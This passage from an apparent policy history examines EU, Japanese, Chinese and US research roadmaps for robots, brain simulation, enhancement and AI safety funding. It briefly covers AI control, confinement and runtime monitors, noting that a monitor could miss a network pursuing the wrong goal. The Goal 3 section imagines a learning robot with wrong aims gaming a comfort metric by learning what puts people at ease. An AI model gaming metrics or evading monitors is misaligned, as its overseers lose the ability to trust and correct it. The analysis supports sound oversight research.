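One of the projects that followed, RobotCub, received €8.5 million to build iCub, a robot the size of a small child. Neuroscientists and developmental psychologists worked with engineers on it to test whether a machine could learn as infants do, by reaching for things and handling them. They published the design so that others could copy it, and dozens of laboratories have since used an iCub. The project fit the expert group's definition of convergence, in which several disciplines help each other towards a shared goal, but the group had no influence on the call that funded it.

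In the Seventh Framework Programme the line grew into "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics", with about €193 million for its first two years. By the end of the programme the Commission had spent more than €500 million on over 130 robotics projects. European manufacturers formed a robotics platform in 2005 and wrote their own research agendas, which stressed competitiveness and the needs of an ageing population. The calls did steer research, by requesting new abilities and bringing together new combinations of people. But industrial policy and the interests of computer scientists explain the calls far better than the convergence debate does.

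Some of the robotics money went to safety research aimed at preventing injuries. Researchers in the PHRIENDS project and its successor, SAPHARI, studied how robots could work in contact with people. Related crash tests measured how hard a robot arm could hit someone before it caused harm. This research helped engineers set limits for robots that share a workspace with people. The Commission also gave about €1.5 million to RoboLaw, in which lawyers and philosophers studied liability, prostheses and other legal problems of robotics. None of these projects dealt with loss of control over a very capable machine.

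### The promise of a simulated brain

In January 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", which could each receive up to €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had led the proposal. He wanted to combine what scientists knew about brain cells into a computer simulation of the entire human brain. In a 2009 talk he had said this was possible within ten years.

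The project was a roadmap in the strict sense, but its promoters justified it by promising better treatment for brain disease and computers that would work more like brains, rather than human enhancement. Some of the work predated the project. Markram had started his own simulation project in 2005, and two groups that joined, in Manchester and Heidelberg, were already building brain-like computers with other funding.

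The simulation was to start from the details of cells and their connections. In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. More computing power could reduce that gap, but nobody had the measurements needed to build a model of a whole human brain, or a reliable way to tell whether it was thinking.

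This objection predated the project. Andler and colleagues noted in 2008 that many cognitive scientists considered the lowest levels of the brain largely irrelevant to explaining the higher ones. A perfect record of every chemical signal might explain a memory no better than a record of every transistor explains a word processor.

The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a section on cognitive neuroscience from the core plan for the next phase. Scientists sent the Commission an open letter that about 800 people eventually signed. They criticised the project's narrow approach and its management, called for an independent review, and threatened to boycott its partner projects. Ten years earlier, the Commission's expert group had urged it to expand its commitment to cognitive science.

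In March 2015, a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, largely supported the critics. It found that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and recommended that the project restore cognitive neuroscience and concentrate on shared tools. A larger board took control from the small executive group around Markram, and in 2016 Katrin Amunts, who maps the brain's structure, became scientific director. The project's main aim changed from simulating a brain to providing data, software and computing power to other scientists.

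### What the money bought

The European Union paid the project about €406 million:

| Period | Purpose | EU money (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | Start-up phase | 54 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | Main project | 89 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | Main project | 88 |
| 2018 to 2023 | Shared computing facilities | 25 |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | Main project | 150 |

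With other contributions, the total came to about €607 million. Under the original plan, the Union would provide roughly half of the €1 billion, and national governments and partners would provide the rest. On that basis, most of the shortfall came from the governments and partners, which paid about 40 percent of their expected share, while the Union paid about 80 percent of its own.

The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. It had produced a detailed atlas of more than 200 brain areas and several thousand scientific papers. Researchers in Marseille had also developed computer models of individual epilepsy patients, to help surgeons find where seizures begin, and started a clinical trial with several hundred people. The shared tools became a permanent service called EBRAINS, which the Union has continued to fund on a smaller scale. These results are useful, but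 a government could have funded an atlas and a data service without promising to simulate a brain.

The vision did affect research, since the Commission is unlikely to have given so much to one neuroscience project without it. Critics then got the money redirected towards work that most neuroscientists considered more useful, so the vision had more influence on winning the budget than on how scientists spent it.

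### Neurorobotics and ethics

The project also built software that connects a model of a brain to a robot. A simulated camera or touch sensor sends signals to the model, the model's response drives the robot's simulated muscles or motors, and the movement changes what the sensors detect next. Scientists can use this loop to test whether a theory, such as one about eye movement, works when the model controls a body. Some also connected the software to physical robots. The software was useful in the laboratory but had little visible effect on commercial robots, whose makers mostly adopted other methods of machine learning.

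The project had a section for ethics and social research from the start, which received a few percent of the budget. Its members dealt with patient data and animal experiments, organised discussions with citizens, and studied how robots and intelligent machines might affect society, mostly through jobs, privacy and responsibility. Philosophers in the project also asked whether a machine could be conscious. No budget heading is known to have covered loss of control, although a working simulation of a human mind would have made that problem acute.

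In 2018 the ethics team examined the military and security uses of brain research. The project could fund only civilian work, consistent with what the expert group had wanted in 2004. But it published its results and shared its tools, and the team pointed out that armies and intelligence services could use them even if their original purpose was civilian.

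## Robots and augmented bodies in Japanese and Chinese plans, 1998 to 2026

Japan's government made human enhancement a research goal in 2020, after two decades of paying for robots. In 1998 the trade ministry, which had run the Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s, started the Humanoid Robotics Project, a five-year programme to build human-shaped robots that could work among people. The director of the centre that oversaw the research told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Robot butler, a Jeeves for the cyber-age* (1999), that officials and companies had been discussing how to sell more robots since the mid-1980s. They expected an ageing population, fewer children and more women who wanted to work, so they turned to robots for the home.

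Honda, a private company, did the hardest early work. It had been developing a walking robot in secret since 1986, and when it showed one in 1996, the news was "a brutal shock" to many researchers, according to *Humanoid Robots* (2021). The ministry's project followed soon afterwards and centred on Honda's robot.

Accounts of the project's budget differ widely. In 1999 The Christian Science Monitor put government funding at $85 million, which may have been an early hope. *Japanese researchers labor to spawn robot industry* (2002) gives $37.7 million. The roboticist Hirochika Inoue, who led the project, told Japan's science council that the total was about ¥4 billion, or roughly $33 million (Inoue, 2003). His figure is probably the best, since he gave it after the project had ended.

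Engineers spent two years building a shared robot and simulation software, and three years trying them on five jobs: inspecting industrial plants, helping patients, watching over empty buildings, driving construction machines and working outdoors with people. The main product, a robot called HRP-2, was 154 centimetres tall and weighed 58 kilograms. According to AIST (2002), the government institute that developed it with Kawada Industries, HRP-2 was the first human-sized robot that could lie down and get up again. AIST described this as a first step towards a robot that was "safe against its falling", using "safe" to mean reliable.

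The project's engineers chose remote control over robots that learn because they thought enough "brain power" would require an immense computer. *Telexistence Cockpit for Humanoid Biped Robot*, by Tachi, Komoriya and colleagues, describes a control room where an operator saw, heard and felt what a distant robot sensed. In a mock shop, the operator used the robot's arms to stack blocks, open a glass cupboard and put a can in a basket. Japan's planners returned to this idea twenty years later under the name "cybernetic avatar".

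The promised industry did not appear. In 2002 a trade association predicted yearly sales of ¥1.5 trillion for everyday robots by 2010, and Inoue expected the first "life support partners" for elderly people around then. Hirohisa Hirukawa, who led the HRP-2 group, however, hoped to sell perhaps ten of the robots within five years and expected robots to do household chores in 2025 at the earliest. The ministry was already looking at other designs because it wanted useful machines sooner. When reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, the operator sent in American robots first, although plant inspection had been one of the project's five trial jobs.

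Hirohiko Arai, a roboticist at AIST, thought the problem went beyond humanoids. In *On the Problems of Academic Robot Research*, he argued that most robot research succeeded academically but failed as practical technology. The Humanoid Robotics Project fits that description. It steered research by giving laboratories in Japan and abroad a common robot and common software, which they used for years, but it had almost no effect on the care of old people.

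### A day with the Inobe family

In September 2006 Japan's new prime minister, Shinzō Abe, told his innovation minister, Sanae Takaichi, to prepare a long-term strategy called Innovation 25. The Innovation 25 Strategy Council's *Interim Report* (2007) includes a short story about a family on 5 February 2025. The family's name, Inobe, comes from the Japanese word for innovation. Three generations live with a robot the size of a schoolchild, listed among the relatives as "younger brother?". The robot cleans the house, plans the bath, keeps track of when everyone will be home and connects the household's other machines.

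The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson considers the plan a conservative fantasy. In *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), she argues that "renovation" would describe it better than "innovation", because it uses new machines to preserve a traditional household headed by a man. In her view, officials assumed that women would be more willing to marry, have children and live with elderly relatives if robots did the housework and caring while the women worked from home.

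The original story only partly supports Robertson. The mother, Yumiko, has kept her job through the births of two children and credits family policy for her career. She, her husband and her mother-in-law take turns cooking, and her husband makes dinner that evening. But Yumiko still manages the home. She asks the robot about the cleaning and the bath, and she has asked her mother-in-law to buy the food. Robertson's point about the family's structure is stronger, since three-generation households were already becoming rarer in Japan.

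Takaichi was more cautious about technology in her introduction than in the story. She mentioned elderly couples who had died together because of poverty or exhaustion from caregiving, and warned that better care machines would not help such people unless neighbours and public services made sure the benefits reached them.

By 5 February 2025, the date on which the story is set, Japanese families could have its video calls, machine translation, cashless payments and work from home. Doctors had a drug that modestly slowed Alzheimer's disease, but it was far less effective than the treatment that lets the story's grandmother live normally. Japan had put two small robots on the Moon, while the story's evening news shows one there. Nobody could yet buy a household robot like the one the story's family has as a younger brother.

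Innovation 25 mostly relabelled existing robotics policy. The science council had already chosen next-generation robots as a theme for coordinated research in fiscal 2005, according to the Cabinet Office's 2009 review of that work. In March 2006 a working group led by Kazuo Tanie and Tomomasa Sato drafted a strategy for robots in homes and towns, using the same arguments about a shrinking workforce (Tanie and Sato, 2006). The cabinet's *Innovation 25* (2007) said its technology roadmap would follow the existing five-year science plan. The Cabinet Office's *Policy Roadmap towards an Innovation Nation* lists robots that help with daily life among services whose regulations needed review. Abe resigned three months after the cabinet approved the strategy, which probably hurt the strategy.

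Officials were more successful with safety rules. In its 2006 report, the Robot Policy Study Group recommended reducing risks at the design stage, collecting accident data and clarifying who would be liable for injuries. The trade ministry issued guidelines the next year. From 2009 to 2013 it paid for a project on safe service robots, including a centre in Tsukuba where engineers could crash, shake and overload them. That work outlasted the vision of the Inobe family and contributed to ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots published in 2014. The project funded safety research in two of the four senses, harm to users and reliability.

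### What care robots did in a nursing home

From fiscal 2013 the government subsidised care robots directly. The trade ministry, now called METI, wrote in its *Basic Research Plan* for robotic care devices (2017) that companies held back because they could not see a market and rarely heard from users. It proposed to start from the needs of care workers, cut prices by dropping weak projects at each stage, and use public support to get large numbers of machines into care homes. It budgeted about ¥2.4 billion for the first year. The health ministry later set aside ¥5.2 billion in a supplementary budget to help care homes buy equipment.

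The New Robot Strategy of 2015 set targets of a ¥50 billion domestic care-robot market by 2020 and of 80 percent for the share of carers and of patients willing to use such robots. The strategy called robots "a key to growth" and cited American research spending and Google's purchase of robotics companies (Cabinet Secretariat, 2015). The market was far below the target in 2020. A 2019 national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about a tenth had introduced any care robot.

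James Wright, an anthropologist, saw why during fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at a nursing home near Tokyo with about 80 residents. He described it in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home tried three machines:

- Hug helped carers lift residents out of bed. Staff stopped using it after a few days because they had to wheel it from room to room, which took time away from residents, and few residents could use it comfortably.
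- Paro, a furry robot seal, was popular. But one resident kept trying to remove its fur, and another refused to eat or sleep without it, so staff had to supervise them.
- Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercises. Residents joined in only when a carer stood beside it and copied its movements, and after a few weeks they were bored with its routines.

Each robot was meant to save labour, but instead the staff had to look after it. Wright feared that wider use would turn skilled carers into low-paid machine minders.

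A study of about 860 Japanese nursing homes gives a more favourable picture than the study of a single home. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka reported in 2021 that homes with robots employed more carers and had less difficulty keeping them. Many of these robots were sensors that monitor residents at night and need little attention. The two studies are compatible if simple equipment helps and machines that imitate a carer do not. Neither study found that robots had replaced staff, which was the reason many officials gave for funding them. The extra jobs in the larger study were mostly part-time or temporary, which partly supports Wright's fear.

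The subsidies continued under programmes that ran from 2018 to 2020 and from 2021 onward. The medical research agency reported that the money had also paid for safety standards, manuals and studies of whether the devices worked (AMED, 2021).

### Moonshot and the cybernetic avatar

Japan's most ambitious enhancement plan is the Moonshot Research and Development Program, named after the American Moon landings. The government set aside ¥100 billion for it in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2018 and soon added ¥15 billion. That was nearly thirty times the cost of the Humanoid Robotics Project, but the money initially covered seven goals, including ones on disease, food and quantum computers.

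Goal 1, managed by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), is a society in which people are "free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time by 2050". Under the heading "Augmented Creatures", the working group's December 2019 draft included exoskeletons, "bio-mechanical" cyborgs, brain–machine interfaces, stress-resistant people and learning during sleep. Plants and animals were also candidates for augmentation (JST's *Wrap Up Presentations on the Moonshot Goals*, 2019). In the longer report for the *Moonshot International Symposium*, the group also proposed "Avatar Capitalism", an economy in which people work through remote bodies.

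The official version concentrates on the cybernetic avatar, a robot or on-screen character that a person controls from a distance. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* sets these targets:

| Part of Goal 1 | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar infrastructure | One person operates more than 10 avatars on one task, as fast and accurately as one avatar | Several people run large numbers of robots and avatars together on complex tasks |
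| Avatar life | Anyone willing can augment body, thinking and senses for specific tasks | Anyone willing can augment all three "to the top level" |

The first row covers augmentation. The second allows enhancement, which JST emphasized in its publicity. In *Cybernetic Avatars*, the agency imagined an aesthetic sense stored online and implanted in users' brains. In *Cybernetic Avatar Life*, an artist installs an expert's craftsmanship in her brain, and tiny avatars inside the body treat disease.

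The funded research has been closer to the first row. JST began with three projects in 2020. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's team has developed a shared software platform for remote robots and animated characters, and has tested the robots and characters in public places. Kouta Minamizawa's team studies how people can share bodies and skills through avatars. It has worked with a Tokyo café where people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots they control from home. Ryota Kanai's team works on brain interfaces. JST later added other projects, including some on microscopic devices inside the body.

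The company avatarin's group in Minamizawa's project had an ambitious goal. It was supposed to model experts' skills and transfer them, which resembles the artist's brain upgrade. In practice, the group did ordinary engineering, using imitation learning, in which a machine learns from examples of people doing a job. From fiscal 2023, the project merged its skills-transfer work into a group building a cloud service and promoting international standards.

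The 2030 target depends heavily on AI, although the plan presents it as an extension of human ability. If one person divides a minute equally among ten avatars, each gets six seconds of attention. To work as well as a robot with its own operator, each avatar must run itself for the other 54 seconds. Engineers can meet the target only by making the avatars more autonomous, and as they do, the operator knows less about what each one is doing.

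Goal 3 explicitly calls for autonomous robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, "evolve" in intelligence and act alongside people by 2050. By 2030, officials want robots that more than 90 percent of people feel comfortable with, systems that make scientific discoveries in specific fields, and machines that work unattended in dangerous places under human supervision. One project aims to give everyone a single robot for life that can cook, clean and care for its owner, similar to the Inobe family's robot "younger brother" but with a later target date.

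Outside reviewers assess each of the programme's goals in its third and fifth years, and a goal can run for at most ten years. These rules are stricter than Innovation 25's, but the ten-year limit means that the teams who started in 2020 will have finished long before anyone can judge the 2050 promises. The work can be judged sooner by its commercial use, and in September 2025 researchers from Goal 1 presented their results in Osaka as "technology seeds" for start-ups.

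Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. In March 2026 a council set up by her cabinet announced a target of a ¥20 trillion market for AI-driven robots by 2040, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026). She has therefore presented robot roadmaps nineteen years apart. The later one puts AI and semiconductors first among 17 fields for investment.

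### Hybrid intelligence in China's AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed "human-machine hybrid augmented intelligence" as a basic research subject in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, a paper published that year by the engineer Zheng Nanning and colleagues, describes two forms of it. In the first, a person remains part of the system as it works. For example, a program that reads medical scans passes the doubtful ones to a doctor and learns from the doctor's answers. In the second, engineers build features of human thinking, such as intuition, into the software.

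The first form is the partnership between people and computers that Licklider proposed in 1960, with machine learning added. The State Council's list also included "brain-machine collaboration" and behaviour that people and machines would improve together, so it allowed for direct links to the brain.

The 2017 plan separately called for brain-inspired computing, in which researchers would copy how the brain perceives, learns and remembers in the hope of making machines more flexible and efficient. In 2019 a team at Tsinghua University published Tianjic, a chip that runs both ordinary neural networks and more brain-like ones, and used it to steer a riderless bicycle. The team had begun this work before the plan. Like DARPA's brain-like chips, it has had little influence on mainstream AI so far.

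The plan set targets for industry, including a core AI sector worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, but had no research budget of its own. Research funding came through other programmes. The science ministry's first call under its AI "megaproject", in October 2018, offered about 870 million yuan, and one topic was hybrid intelligence with a human in the loop. In 2021 the ministry opened a brain-science programme with about 3.1 billion yuan in its first call, some of it for brain-inspired computing. The 2018 call is good evidence that the plan steered research, because officials turned a phrase from the plan into a topic that laboratories could apply for funding to study.

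### Humanoids, brain interfaces and the five-year plan

In its October 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology predicted that they would be as disruptive as computers, smartphones and electric cars. It called for China to master the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" (movement control) and limbs, and to begin volume production, by 2025. It also called for a secure supply chain and robots at work across the economy by 2027.

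The ministry did not announce a fund with the guidance, but the guidance signalled which industry the central government favoured. Chinese cities compete to host such industries, and state-backed investors follow the same priorities. The city of Beijing had announced a 10 billion yuan robotics fund a few months earlier. In 2025 the central government planned a venture-capital fund intended to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for technologies including robots. Companies also had their own reasons to invest. Tesla had announced a humanoid in 2021, and Chinese firms such as UBTech had been building them for years.

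By November 2025 China had more than 150 humanoid-robot companies, and the state planning agency publicly warned against a flood of near-identical products. Factories were producing thousands of humanoids a year, which met the 2025 production target in a narrow sense, but many of the buyers were laboratories, schools and entertainment businesses. In a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished, with engineers running alongside.

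In the summer of 2025, seven Chinese government bodies issued a policy for brain–computer interfaces. By 2027 they want electrodes, chips and complete devices that match the best in the world, along with two or three industrial clusters, and by 2030 they want two or three globally influential companies. The policy covers medical implants and headsets for consumers and for workers in mines, power stations and chemical plants, where a device might warn that someone is about to faint.

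In March 2025 China's national insurance agency created standard charges for fitting and removing brain interfaces, and Hubei province set the first prices, including 6,552 yuan (about $900) for implanting one. Hospitals could then bill for the operation, although insurance would not necessarily cover it. Companies developing implants could therefore expect a medical market, which the American enhancement plans of 2002 had not offered them.

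China's Communist Party leaders named brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) among the "future industries" for the five-year plan of 2026 to 2030. China's legislature approved the full plan in March 2026.

| Chinese plan | Main target | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | None in the plan; research calls from 2018 |
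| Humanoid guidance, 2023 | Volume production by 2025, secure supply chain by 2027 | None in the guidance; city and state-backed funds |
| Brain-interface policy, 2025 | World-class devices by 2027, leading companies by 2030 | None in the policy; hospital charges and local investment |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | New growth from "future industries" | No separate sum for either technology; a signal to ministries, provinces and investors |

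Budget lines alone understate the effect of these plans, which worked through officials and investors who expected others to act on them, much as the sociology of expectations predicts. The weakness of this method is that it favors results that are easy to count. A city can open a robot factory within a year, but it takes longer to find a job that a humanoid does better than a cheaper machine.

### Ethics money in Japan and rules in China

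Moonshot has funded research on ethics, social effects and security inside its technical projects. In the Goal 3 project on lifelong robots, scholars work with Cambridge and Stanford to survey what people in different cultures want from robots. They plan to turn the results into design principles, test these in trials, and produce a kit that teaches users about robots (JST's *One Smart Robot per Person, for Life*, 2025). In Goal 1, the lawyer Fumio Shimpo leads a project on whether people can trust an avatar, including how to check who is controlling it. Kanai's team has published guides to the evidence behind consumer brain devices.

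China's approach relies more on approval rules than on research grants. In February 2024 a national ethics committee published guidelines for brain–computer interface research. The guidelines give priority to restoring lost abilities, allow research on enhancement only under strict rules and where the benefit is clear, and advise against interfaces that replace or weaken a person's ability to make decisions. They are advisory, but regulations in force since December 2023 require a second expert review for some risky research, including certain implant trials, systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour or emotions, and highly autonomous decision systems in dangerous settings.

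In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect "mental privacy" and freedom of thought and to require explicit consent for using brain data. It advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using brain devices to monitor productivity. It is not binding and has no research fund.

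The recommendation is hard to reconcile with China's plan for headsets in mines and power stations. A sensor that detects fainting can also record whether a miner is tired or distracted, and an employer who bought it for safety may find that kind of monitoring more profitable. Miners who could lose their jobs for refusing to wear a headset have not freely consented to wearing it.

| Source | Harm to users | Social and ethical effects | Reliability and security | Loss of control |
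|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot ethics work | Partly | Yes, with funding | Yes, with funding | No |
| China's brain-interface guidelines | Yes | Yes | Partly, mainly data | No, but they protect human decisions |
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes | Yes | Partly, mainly data | No |

China's rule on highly autonomous decision systems comes closest to addressing loss of control. It requires someone outside the laboratory to review the research before it starts, but the reviewers would still need a way to tell whether a system had the wrong aims.

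Goal 3 needs such a test more than the others because its robots are supposed to keep learning and "evolve" after they leave the factory. The goal's main measure of acceptance for 2030 is whether 90 percent of people feel comfortable acting alongside the robots. Robot makers can raise that number by giving the robots softer voices or slower movements. A robot that had learned the wrong aim could easily do well on this measure, especially if it had also learned what puts people at ease.

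## National AI strategies and the place of safety in them, 2016 to 2026

Enhancing people was no longer a main goal when the US government wrote its first national plans for AI in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates federal research, published two documents that October. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set seven priorities for federally funded research, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gave policy advice. The 2002 converging-technologies report had listed fast links between brains and machines first among its visions, but the 2016 research plan mentions brain interfaces in brackets, as one example of a device that might run AI software.

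The plan gave augmentation much more attention. Human–AI collaboration was its second priority, and the task force that drafted it expected most AI systems to work with people instead of replacing them. It described three roles: AI could support a person's memory and predictions, take over some functions when the person is overloaded, or do jobs that people do badly, such as reacting within moments in a nuclear control room. DARPA's Augmented Cognition teams had tried to build systems for the second role a decade earlier. The task force also wanted systems that would notice a mistake during a medical procedure or remind users of relevant past experiences, and most of its ideas about augmentation were similar to Engelbart's.

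To show that such research pays off, the task force said that DARPA's learning assistant, PAL, had created the technology Apple sold as Siri. This gives PAL too much credit, because it was only one of Siri's origins.

### Value alignment in a research plan

Safety and security were the fourth priority. The task force gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. Engineers cannot test every situation a system will encounter, a system that keeps learning may change in ways they did not predict, its users behave differently from one another, and the goals programmers write down may differ from the ones they intended ("goal misspecification").

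The section ends with a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It concerns systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and it calls for four kinds of research:

- Self-monitoring would check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement would keep a system from getting out while engineers evaluate it.
- Value learning would let a system infer what its users want.
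- Provably resistant value frameworks would survive the system's changes to itself.

This is research on loss of control, although the task force did not use that term. The plan went further than the 2003 nanotechnology law, which named superhuman AI as a concern but proposed no research on it. The plan also cited several papers by AI safety researchers. Jason Matheny, one of the task force's two chairs, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied risks from advanced AI. His background may explain why the plan included the subject, though no published account confirms this.

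The council seems to take the opposite position in the companion document. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's advisers called it very unlikely that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence within 20 years (before 2036).

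The two documents conflict less than these phrases suggest. The council did not want fear of superintelligence to drive regulation, but in the same paragraph it recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". MIRI, a non-profit that researches the subject, called the result "very promising" in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

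The council's reasoning was still weak at one point, because work on privacy and ordinary security does not produce a value framework that stays intact when an AI system modifies itself. A government that took the fears seriously would therefore spend its research money differently from one that did not. Neither document specified an amount of funding for research on such a framework. The plan's only two recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating AI research and to study the workforce.

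The government had asked for public comments and received 161. In the sample MIRI published, several respondents asked for money. The Future of Humanity Institute listed four topics that were ready to fund, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers start early on systems that learn what their users value. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, wanted a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", but added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI misunderstood the technology. The association's answer is the most useful of these because it shows that someone could reject the long-term forecast and still want the research.

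The council also asked researchers how officials might recognise that general AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for success at broad, loosely defined jobs, such as cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others suggested watching for a single method that replaced many specialised ones, or for a solution to a particular problem, most often transfer learning. Large language models have since gone a long way towards meeting the last two tests, but no robot can yet clean a house as well as a person. An official watching for all three signs would have had good reason to revisit the 20-year estimate well before 2026.

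### From augmenting minds to protecting jobs

President Trump ordered agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets in February 2019, and the White House revised the plan that June. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) opens with a letter tying it to this order and to keeping American leadership in AI. The revision kept most of the 2016 text, including the passage on value alignment, and added updates and an eighth priority, partnerships with companies. The update on human-AI collaboration covered systems that "complement and augment" human abilities and gave more attention to the future of work. The update on safety concentrated on robustness, including against attacks that trick an AI system with altered data.

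Congress wrote the national AI effort into law at the start of 2021. The United States Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists four purposes: American leadership in research, leadership in "trustworthy" AI, a prepared workforce, and coordination between agencies. Human augmentation is not among them. The chapter includes safety among the issues on which agencies should support research, listing it after ethical, legal and environmental issues. An advisory committee must report on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", but the law does not address what the government should do if progress is fast.

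The law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This would probably still cover a system that had come to pursue some other objective, because people gave it objectives at the start, but the wording describes AI as though it always pursues the objectives people give it.

The Biden administration revised the plan again in May 2023, reaffirming the eight priorities and adding one on international collaboration (*National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), in AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and policies). The new text on human-AI collaboration covered teams of people and machines and how to measure their performance. Human augmentation no longer had its own heading. In the safety section, officials mentioned existential risk from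 artificial general intelligence but mostly asked for research on testing, verification and security.

The second Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with about 90 policy actions. The administration promised that AI would complement Americans' work, a promise that was by then nearly all that remained of the augmentation idea. It also told DARPA to lead a programme, with NSF and the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), AI control and resistance to attack. In AI safety research, "control" usually means preventing a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong aims. The White House justified the programme on the more practical ground that armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot easily rely on a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

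| Document | Augmentation | Safety | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan, 2016 | Second priority; includes wearable and implanted devices | Fourth priority; includes value alignment | No sum |
| Revision, 2019 | Kept, with more on the future of work | Kept, with more on robustness | No sum |
| AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Not among the purposes | One of several societal issues; advisers report on general AI | No fixed share |
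| Revision, 2023 | Human–AI teams | Mentions existential risk; mainly testing and security | No sum |
| Action Plan, 2025 | AI to complement workers | DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness | No sum |

Safety remained in national strategies through every change of government, but after 2016 the wording shifted back and forth between ordinary reliability and loss of control. Governments stopped presenting augmentation as a research goal and used it instead to reassure people about employment. Keeping that promise does not require a laboratory, so it is a weaker reason to fund research than the promises of 2002 were.

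### Robots that work beside people

The clearest case of a plan leading to augmentation research came earlier, in robotics. In 2009, American roboticists led by Henrik Christensen presented a national roadmap to members of Congress. Two years later, President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative, in which NSF, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture would offer up to $70 million for robots that work beside people. The agencies called these machines "co-robots" and wanted them to have a "symbiotic" relationship with their human partners, a term Licklider had used in 1960.

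Cang Ye at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock developed one of the programme's first health projects, a robotic cane for blind people. A camera on the cane measured the surroundings in three dimensions, a computer worked out where the user was, and a motorised tip steered towards the destination. The cane restores an ability without altering the body. Safety in the programme mostly meant preventing robots from hurting people near them.

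In its first five years the initiative spent roughly $135 million on about 230 projects, an average of less than $600,000 each. It meets the tests of steering fairly well, because the money came through a new competition and applicants had to explain how their robot would work with people. But engineers at Northwestern University had invented collaborative robots, or "cobots", in the 1990s, and a laboratory already studying robot arms could easily add a human partner to its proposal. NSF broadened the theme twice and stopped running competitions under that name after 2022. Robotics research continued in a general programme that did not require co-robots.

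NSF's AI institutes came later and were larger. The agency announced the first seven in 2020 and had 25 by 2023, most with about $20 million over five years. The 2020 law gave them a permanent legal basis. Under the United States Code, an institute devoted to one sector, such as farming or health, must include a component on the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI in that sector. This is a condition of funding, but an institute can meet it without studying loss of control.

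Human–AI collaboration became a topic in the competition. One institute, led by the University of Colorado, studies AI partners for groups of school pupils. Another, led by Georgia Tech, develops assistants for older people with mild memory problems and the relatives who look after them. In these cases a priority in the national plan turned into a call for proposals and then into new teams, although NSF's own computer scientists had helped write the plan and might have chosen the same topics without it.

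DARPA used the language more loosely. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion to turn computers from tools into partners. DARPA said the sum covered "new and existing programs", so some of the money was relabelled.

### What the government paid for safety

NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its first programme devoted to AI safety, in February 2023, more than six years after safety became a national research priority. It planned to spend $20 million on the programme over two years. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and the related foundation Good Ventures contributed about half.

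The call excluded proposals that made a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. For example, more training data can make an image-recognition program safer by reducing its mistakes, but a company would probably pay for that general improvement anyway. Applicants had to show a benefit specific to safety, such as a way to detect that a system has met conditions outside its training. This unusually strict rule makes relabelling much harder, and few of the enhancement programmes had anything comparable. In late 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million.

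DARPA has worked longer on assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what its users expect. In its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018, engineers added monitors that check a learning system as it runs. Boeing used one with a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway using camera images. If the images became too unlike those in training, the monitor could slow or stop the aircraft. Another programme, GARD, developed defences against altered inputs, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread an object, and released its testing tools for free. Later programmes sought mathematical guarantees of what a model can do and paid teams to attack military AI systems. All of this work concerns reliability and security. The runway monitor, for example, checks the situation the network is in, so it would not detect a network that interpreted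 the situation correctly but pursued the wrong goal.

Safety's share of federal AI research is hard to calculate. The United States Code requires a yearly budget report that breaks AI spending down by department, but it does not require a figure for safety. The nanotechnology law of 2003 had at least obliged officials to report what they spent on societal concerns. The best available comparisons each count something different:

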